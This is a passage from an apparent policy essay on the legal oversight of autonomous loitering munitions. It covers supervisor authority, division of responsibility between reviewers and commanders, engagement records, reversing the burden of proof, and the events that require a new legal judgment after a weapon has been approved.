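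While the weapon is in use, the supervisor checks whether the facts still match the plan. The supervisor should have authority to stop the weapon without asking anyone, but not to extend the mission. If the munition has found no radar after 40 minutes, extending the search by ten minutes requires a new check of the sites and a new decision by the commander.

Dividing the work is risky because the reviewers may assume that the commander will check for civilians, while the commander assumes that an approved weapon is safe to use. SIPRI's experts wanted states to set out the roles of everyone involved, including programmers and the people who label training data. A simple remedy is for the reviewers to list every question they have left to the commander, such as "are there other radar transmitters in the area?", and for the commander to answer each one in writing before launch.

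### Records and the burden of proof

The record made before launch should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision. It should include the times, the cap on strikes and the estimate of civilian arrivals, as well as the software version, the target profile and the boundary, with the evidence for each. If one limit makes up for a weakness in another, the planners should identify the weakness and explain why they accepted it. The record should also name the person who made the decision and include any objection from the legal adviser.

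After the mission, the staff add to the record what the weapon attacked, when and where, and compare this with what they expected. Amoroso and Tamburrini endorse an older proposal that states should keep a record of each engagement and show it to a treaty body on request if there is enough evidence of illegal autonomous use. Keeping such a record is easy for a ship's gun, because the gun and its data stay on the ship. A munition that has no radio link and destroys itself leaves little except wreckage, so the record made before launch may be most of what an investigator has.

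Inside an army, the people who want to launch the weapon should have to show that its limits are adequate. If nobody knows how often it attacks civilian vehicles, the assessor should not approve the launch just because nobody has proved that the rate is high. This matches the Protocol's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt.

After a strike, however, a prosecutor has to prove a war crime, and a state that accuses another of breaking the law normally has to produce evidence. This is hard for victims and their governments because the attacker holds the trial results and mission records. Nayak and colleagues would reverse the burden of proof for cyber weapons. Under their draft treaty text, the deploying state is responsible for the harm its system causes unless it shows both that the system's control score exceeded the pass mark and that the system acted outside its programmed parameters.

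Reversing the burden of proof makes sense, because the deploying state can most easily produce the evidence. The proposed excuse does not make sense, because it would help a state whose weapon had escaped its limits, which is when the victims have most reason to complain. It also relies on a pass mark calculated using weights that have no published basis. A more modest rule would let a court or investigator draw conclusions against a state that cannot produce the records. Governments would worry about revealing secrets, which closed hearings would partly address, and about false accusations, against which good records are the best protection.

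### Events that require a new judgment

A verdict applies to one version of the weapon and one set of facts. Christen and colleagues warn that a green rating is not permanent, partly because better testing methods may later expose a fault. When something changes, the army needs to know who must judge again and what happens to any weapon already in use.

| Event | Who judges again | What happens meanwhile |
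|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the targeting software | Weapon reviewers | The army keeps using the old version or stops |
| The enemy starts copying the target's signal | Weapon reviewers and commander | No new launches in that area |
| Refugees move towards the search area | Commander | The supervisor recalls the weapon if possible |
| The enemy jams navigation or the radio link | Commander | The weapon follows its tested fail-safe behaviour |
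| The user wants a larger area, more time or more strikes | Commander, or reviewers if it exceeds their conditions | The old limits stay in force |
| The weapon attacks a wrong target | Commander first, then reviewers | The army suspends similar missions |
| A ceasefire begins | Commander | The supervisor recalls or disables the weapon at once |

Some of these events will happen when nobody can reach the weapon. The commander has to consider them before launch, because a new judgment about the radar-hunting munition has no effect once it is in the air. If a ceasefire is likely within the hour, that alone may be a reason to wait.

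One wrong target doesn't prove that the original tests were misleading. If the true rate of wrong strikes is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one in 20 missions is about 18 per cent. The chance of two or more is under 2 per cent, so a second wrong strike in those missions is strong evidence that the rate in combat is higher than the trials suggested. The army should still investigate after the first, because the cause may be a shared fault that would affect every copy of the weapon on the next foggy morning.
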